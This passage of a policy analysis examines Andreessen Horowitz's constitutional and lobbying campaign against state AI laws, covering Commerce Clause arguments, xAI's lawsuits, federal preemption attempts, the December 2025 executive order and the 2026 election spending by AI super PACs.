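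The firm's main policy argument, that rules hurt startups more than large companies, gives little support to its constitutional case. In Exxon v. Governor of Maryland (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations in Maryland. Maryland had no oil producers of its own, so the ban affected only out-of-state companies, but other interstate gas station chains could take over the business. The Court held that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms in it. Roberts accepted that principle in *Ross*. A state law that shifts customers from startups to OpenAI may be bad policy, but the shift alone isn't a burden on interstate commerce.

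To get around this, Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that large companies might capture the lawmaking process and use it to shield themselves from challengers in other states, which would come close to discrimination. The worry is reasonable for California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, but the post offers no evidence that such capture occurred with any of the laws it discusses.

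### The figures on cost

None of the post's cost figures measures what a state AI law costs companies in other states. The largest, "hundreds of millions of dollars annually", comes from a legislative summary of AB 1018, the California bill on automated decisions. As the post acknowledges, this is what California's local government agencies might have to spend, and the summary called the amount unknown. The estimate does suggest that private companies could face large costs too. But spending by California's own agencies isn't a burden on interstate commerce, because Californians would pay for it and can vote out the legislators responsible.

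The post cites a study of Europe's privacy law to show that paperwork hurts small companies more. In the study, profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. But that law governs how businesses of all kinds handle personal data, so a court couldn't use the study to estimate what a safety protocol would cost an AI developer. Under *Exxon*, a gap between small and large firms also isn't enough to strike down a state law.

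New York's size thresholds weaken the comparison further. According to the post, the RAISE Act would force Little Tech to move money and staff into compliance. But the act's main duties have only ever applied to large developers, and a startup that has never trained a frontier model has no obligations under it. The complaint fits AB 1018 better, because that bill's duties depended on what a system helped decide, regardless of its training cost.

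### Do the laws make anyone safer?

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AB 1018 and the RAISE Act have almost no benefits. They write that neither contains "a single provision that strengthens protections" against unsafe or harmful use of AI. But they contradict this in the same post, where they quote the RAISE Act's requirement that developers adopt "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and warn that the act could stop a developer from releasing a model, which is much more than a paperwork requirement. Their criticism is fairer to the amended RAISE Act, which dropped the ban on release and mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

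It is still unclear whether publishing and reporting make models safer. Perault and Ramaswamy see no clear link between them and safety, and say that a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still offer something harmful. They also argue that technical rules become outdated. New York had to revise its bill within months to deal with distillation, and a 1998 child safety law still lists fax as a way to give consent.

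These doubts are fair, but they don't show that the procedures fail, and a lack of evidence helps the state. Under Pike, a court weighs a law's "putative," or supposed, benefits. The pork producers themselves conceded that states may often act against "imperfectly understood" health risks from goods sold within their borders. The risks of frontier AI models are also imperfectly understood, so a court probably wouldn't value New York's interest at zero just because nobody has measured it.

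The post also claims that these laws could make AI less safe, because a small developer that has to study catastrophic harms may neglect routine problems that affect more people. The justices disagreed about whether courts should weigh harms like this. Roberts would have considered the producers' claim that California's law would spread disease among pigs, while Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett said the Commerce Clause doesn't cover noneconomic harms.

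### The evidence gap

The September post asserted that many state AI bills impose costs that "far outweigh local benefits". Seven months later, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote in *The Evidence Gap* that judges "almost never have the data" to make this comparison well. Judges also don't know how far the costs must exceed the benefits for a law to be struck down. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, because the burden has to be clearly excessive, but the cases don't establish whether $3 or $4 would be too much. It may not be possible to calculate a ratio in dollars when the cost is a fragmented market and the benefit is better cybersecurity.

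Their main remedies would produce more evidence:

- Every state AI bill would come with a statement of its expected costs, the harm it addresses, and the less burdensome options that lawmakers rejected.
- The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, would publish cost-benefit analyses of state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary flagged as possibly too burdensome.
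- Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, which would publish the combined data.

They also want states to review their laws every six to twelve months, and judges to receive training in cost-benefit analysis.

The statements in bills are the best of these ideas, and Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that a good record could help a law survive. The federal reviews would be more one-sided. OIRA would examine only laws that officials already suspected, and it answers to a president who has ordered a campaign against state AI laws. The Harvard Law Review essay warned that the president's order could turn the dormant Commerce Clause into a "blunt deregulatory instrument", and choosing laws for review this way would add to that risk. Companies that dislike a law have a reason to report high costs, and if their reports are anonymous, the state can't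 question them.

The firm also hoped for evidence from the Commerce Department, which the president had told to identify burdensome state laws. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, complained that the department still hadn't released its evaluation.

Ramaswamy and Perault say that missing data can lead courts to uphold laws that cost too much or to strike down good laws for lack of evidence. But the test makes the first error far more likely. A challenger who can't show a substantial burden loses before the state has to defend the law, and close cases go to the state because the burden must be clearly excessive. The lack of data therefore favors the states, which gives the firm a strong reason to want that data collected.

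Companies like those Andreessen Horowitz invests in hold much of the missing information. Ramaswamy and Perault agree that companies often know their compliance costs best, but say these companies may fear reprisals from regulators. The firm's stronger argument is that a company needs good figures before it sues, since a court can dismiss a weak complaint before the company can gather evidence through discovery.

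Gorsuch shared the firm's doubts about judges, but he thought that voters and their representatives should make these choices, and that an industry that needs one national rule should ask Congress for it. On that view, the firm would keep its case for a federal statute but lose much of its constitutional argument.

### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, to block the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the act violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, and that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague.

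xAI's Commerce Clause claim closely follows Andreessen Horowitz's argument. xAI stressed that it was based in California and had no offices in Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains xAI's argument that the act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, and that the company might have to retrain its models nationwide for speculative local benefits. Retraining would be a much heavier burden than paperwork. But the act required "reasonable care" against discrimination and didn't order retraining, so xAI would have needed evidence that reasonable care meant retraining.

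On April 24, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI discrimination law. President Trump had created the department's AI task force partly to bring Commerce Clause challenges, but the department relied on equal protection. It argued that the law would make developers discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

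xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on April 27, a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The Washington Legal Foundation counts the case as the task force's first win, but the judge approved an agreement and didn't decide whether the act was constitutional.

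Governor Polis signed the replacement law less than three weeks later. The lawsuit may have made legislators act faster, but Polis had been campaigning to change the original act since well before xAI sued. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing and enforcement was still on hold.

xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. The trial court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

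In July 2026, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to add realistic nudity to pictures. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only a First Amendment claim. xAI made no Commerce Clause argument, even though the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, had struck down the state's drug pricing law a year earlier for reaching beyond its borders. The Justice Department supported xAI again, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). On September 4, the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. He didn't discuss whether xAI's speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

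A ban on certain images lends itself to a speech claim, but xAI may also have chosen one because of the burden of proof. When a state restricts speech because of its content, it generally has to justify the restriction, whereas under Pike the company challenging the law has to prove that the law burdens interstate commerce too much.

No court appears to have ruled yet on a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law. Once Colorado's replacement law and New York's amended RAISE Act take effect in January, companies can show a court evidence of their actual compliance costs.

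## Lobbying, election spending and the bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Perault had written in February that a temporary moratorium could have benefits. In spring 2026, the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, said in the a16z podcast episode *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* that the moratorium "ultimately was the right thing to do". But the moratorium went well beyond the division of powers that the firm had proposed.

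### The 2025 moratorium

The House text covered any state law that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It made no distinction between developing AI and using it. States could still have enforced:

- laws that carried a criminal penalty
- generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology
- laws that made AI easier to deploy

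The moratorium would therefore have blocked civil laws written specifically against harmful uses of AI. Perault and Ramaswamy cited New York's chatbot bill, S7263, as an example of a law that targets harmful use, but the moratorium would have made it unenforceable because the bill creates civil liability only for chatbots.

Most of the state laws at risk of preemption regulated how AI is used. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to a count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Most were narrow rules, such as those on AI in political advertising, and only Colorado's law put significant requirements on developers.

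On the podcast, McCune said it was "simply not true" that the moratorium would have outlawed all state AI legislation. He is right that states would have kept their general laws on fraud and civil rights. Perault was more candid, saying that the firm's view is "not exactly in line with the moratorium" because the firm would let a state pass a fraud law aimed specifically at AI. The firm still defended the moratorium, which would have taken away some of the authority the firm says states should have.

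In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but later withdrew her support. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, so the count overstates how many senators opposed preemption.

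### Can Congress just forbid state laws?

The moratorium also had a constitutional problem because it contained no federal rules for AI companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors in that field.

The leading case is Murphy v. NCAA (2018). Congress had barred states from authorizing sports betting but had not made the betting itself a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law because Congress can regulate people and companies but can't give orders to state legislatures.

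Supporters of the moratorium could have answered by pointing to the 1978 law that deregulated airlines. That law also reads like an order to states, but the Court in *Murphy* interpreted it as giving airlines a right to set their own prices and routes, subject only to federal limits. A court might have found that the moratorium gave AI companies a similar right, though the comparison is imperfect because airlines still had to follow extensive federal safety rules. The objection had less force against Cruz's version, since a state could have kept its AI laws by turning down the money.

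The outside appellate lawyers on the firm's panel discussed these limits in a16z's *Preemption, Explained*. William Jay oversimplified when he said that Congress can tell states not to pass certain laws but can't tell them to pass others. *Murphy* held that Congress can't give state legislatures either kind of order. Congress can, however, regulate private conduct and displace state laws that interfere. Allon Kedem came closer when he said that preemption needs some affirmative source of federal law, though that law needn't cover the same subject as the state laws it displaces. On his account, Congress could constitutionally override state transparency laws without writing a transparency rule. Bullock's view that preemption should match what Congress enacts is therefore policy advice, not a constitutional requirement.

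### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans tried again that fall. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Congress didn't pass it, and on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that used the powers he already had:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce.
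- The Commerce Department would publish a list of burdensome state laws within 90 days.
- The department would withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.

The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety.

The order adopted the firm's theory about interstate commerce but not its distinction between the use and development of AI. It singled out Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which covered those who deploy AI systems as well as those who develop them.

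The firm had close ties to the officials involved. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported, citing current and former aides, that top White House officials regularly make their first outside call to the firm's McCune when considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. On the podcast, McCune credited the administration's AI work partly to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who used to work at the firm. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists other former a16z staff in the administration, including Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor's job has little to do with state AI laws, so Krishnan's role and the calls to McCune are better evidence of influence. They show that the firm had access, but not that it asked for the order or helped write it.

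An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC is right about the president, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because a federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

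The White House then published a framework for Congress. As Perault described it on the podcast, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states their traditional police powers and control over zoning. He liked that the framework focused on fraud and other harmful uses of AI and contained few proposals on its development. The framework was much closer to the firm's published position than the moratorium had been.

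### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of models.

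The draft closely follows the firm's rule on what states may do. S7263 would probably survive, since it regulates those who run chatbots. According to an explanatory document from Trahan's office, the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's law on training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. The watermarking example shows that "development" can be read broadly, because a watermark concerns a product's output and not only how a company trains the model.

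The draft departs from what the firm wants Congress to do. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest developers would face audits twice a year. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

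McCune and Perault had already objected to such duties that spring. McCune said Democrats wanted a federal safety framework like California's, and Perault called such measures "things we would strongly oppose" because they would make it hard for Little Tech to compete. He also counted audits as paperwork that burdens startups without much benefit. This objection is weak against the draft, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a safety framework.

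Safety groups objected to preemption itself. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Preemption would last three years, so "generational" is an overstatement unless Congress renews it. But Carson has a point about the ceiling, because states couldn't update their development rules during that time. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

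Three Democrats and three Republicans released the draft together, but Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. The draft avoids most of the moratorium's constitutional problem because it regulates AI companies directly.

### Lobbying and election money

Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and had reported $1.49 million by August 2025, according to Alamalhodaei (2025), in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. That was slightly more than the venture capital industry's trade group had spent. These totals cover all of the firm's lobbying, not just its work on AI.

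Its founders spent far more on elections. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025, the month it started, and another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to federal election records compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The founders' $50 million made up more than 60 percent of the $80.8 million that the super PACs reported raising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the founders' gifts as individual donations, not the firm's.

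Leading the Future and its affiliated groups gave a higher figure, saying they had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April. One of those groups, the nonprofit Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors, so nobody can check the full amount against election records.

The firm's giving also extends beyond AI. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* cites a New York Times count showing that the firm has given more than $115.5 million to political committees that represent its interests.

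Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Citation Needed says the network hopes to displace stronger state rules on issues such as consumer protection and liability. If so, the founders are funding a campaign for more preemption than their firm asks for in public, because the Roadmap would leave consumer protection and tort claims largely to the states.

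The network spent $37.6 million in 50 races. Its biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Leading the Future's spending helped defeat Bores, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) noted that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

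After that, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was about $5 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, the network had spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary campaign, but she also lost in November, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

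Many of the network's other candidates won, but mostly in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence that it can change a result. The network finished the election with just over $20 million left.

The American Innovators Network, which commissioned Arnold & Porter's memo on the dormant Commerce Clause, has at least one connection to Andreessen Horowitz through Kedem, an Arnold & Porter partner who spoke on the a16z panels. This connection doesn't show who funds the network.

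### Does the firm want weak rules everywhere?

Critics say the industry uses arguments about federalism to avoid strict rules. Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the constant concern is who gets to write them. Her main example was OpenAI, which asked California to toughen a law it had once fought, while its president helped fund a campaign to override state laws. Andreessen Horowitz has been more consistent. It opposed safety frameworks in California and New York, and it opposes them in Congress.

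The firm replies that it supports both federal rules and state enforcement. McCune said "we are not talking about preempting all state law" and compared the firm's proposal to financial regulation, in which federal agencies and states both have a role. Perault wants a division of power that would also stop Texas and Florida from setting national AI policy and would last whichever party was in charge.

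McCune's comparison to national banks weakens his argument, because a national bank needs a federal charter before it opens and federal examiners inspect it afterwards. Andreessen Horowitz opposes anything like this for AI. Perault said he would regard a test that models must pass before release as a form of licensing, and he has similar concerns about voluntary certification that comes with legal protection. He would accept a system in which companies test their models against a choice of affordable federal benchmarks and consumers decide which models are safe.

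The charge is therefore largely fair for rules on developing AI. The firm's proposed federal label would give the public some basic facts about a model but wouldn't require the developer to make the model safer. The charge is less fair for rules on harmful use, where the firm supports new protections for children, better-funded enforcement agencies and some AI-specific state laws.

### Congress after the midterms

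In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. McCune had said in the spring that a federal law could pass by the end of the year or take another two years. As of early December, Congress has not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws, and states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court stops them.

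Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump would still have to sign any such law, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. McCune himself says Democrats want a federal safety framework like California's, so to get preemption, Andreessen Horowitz may have to accept duties it has said it would strongly oppose.
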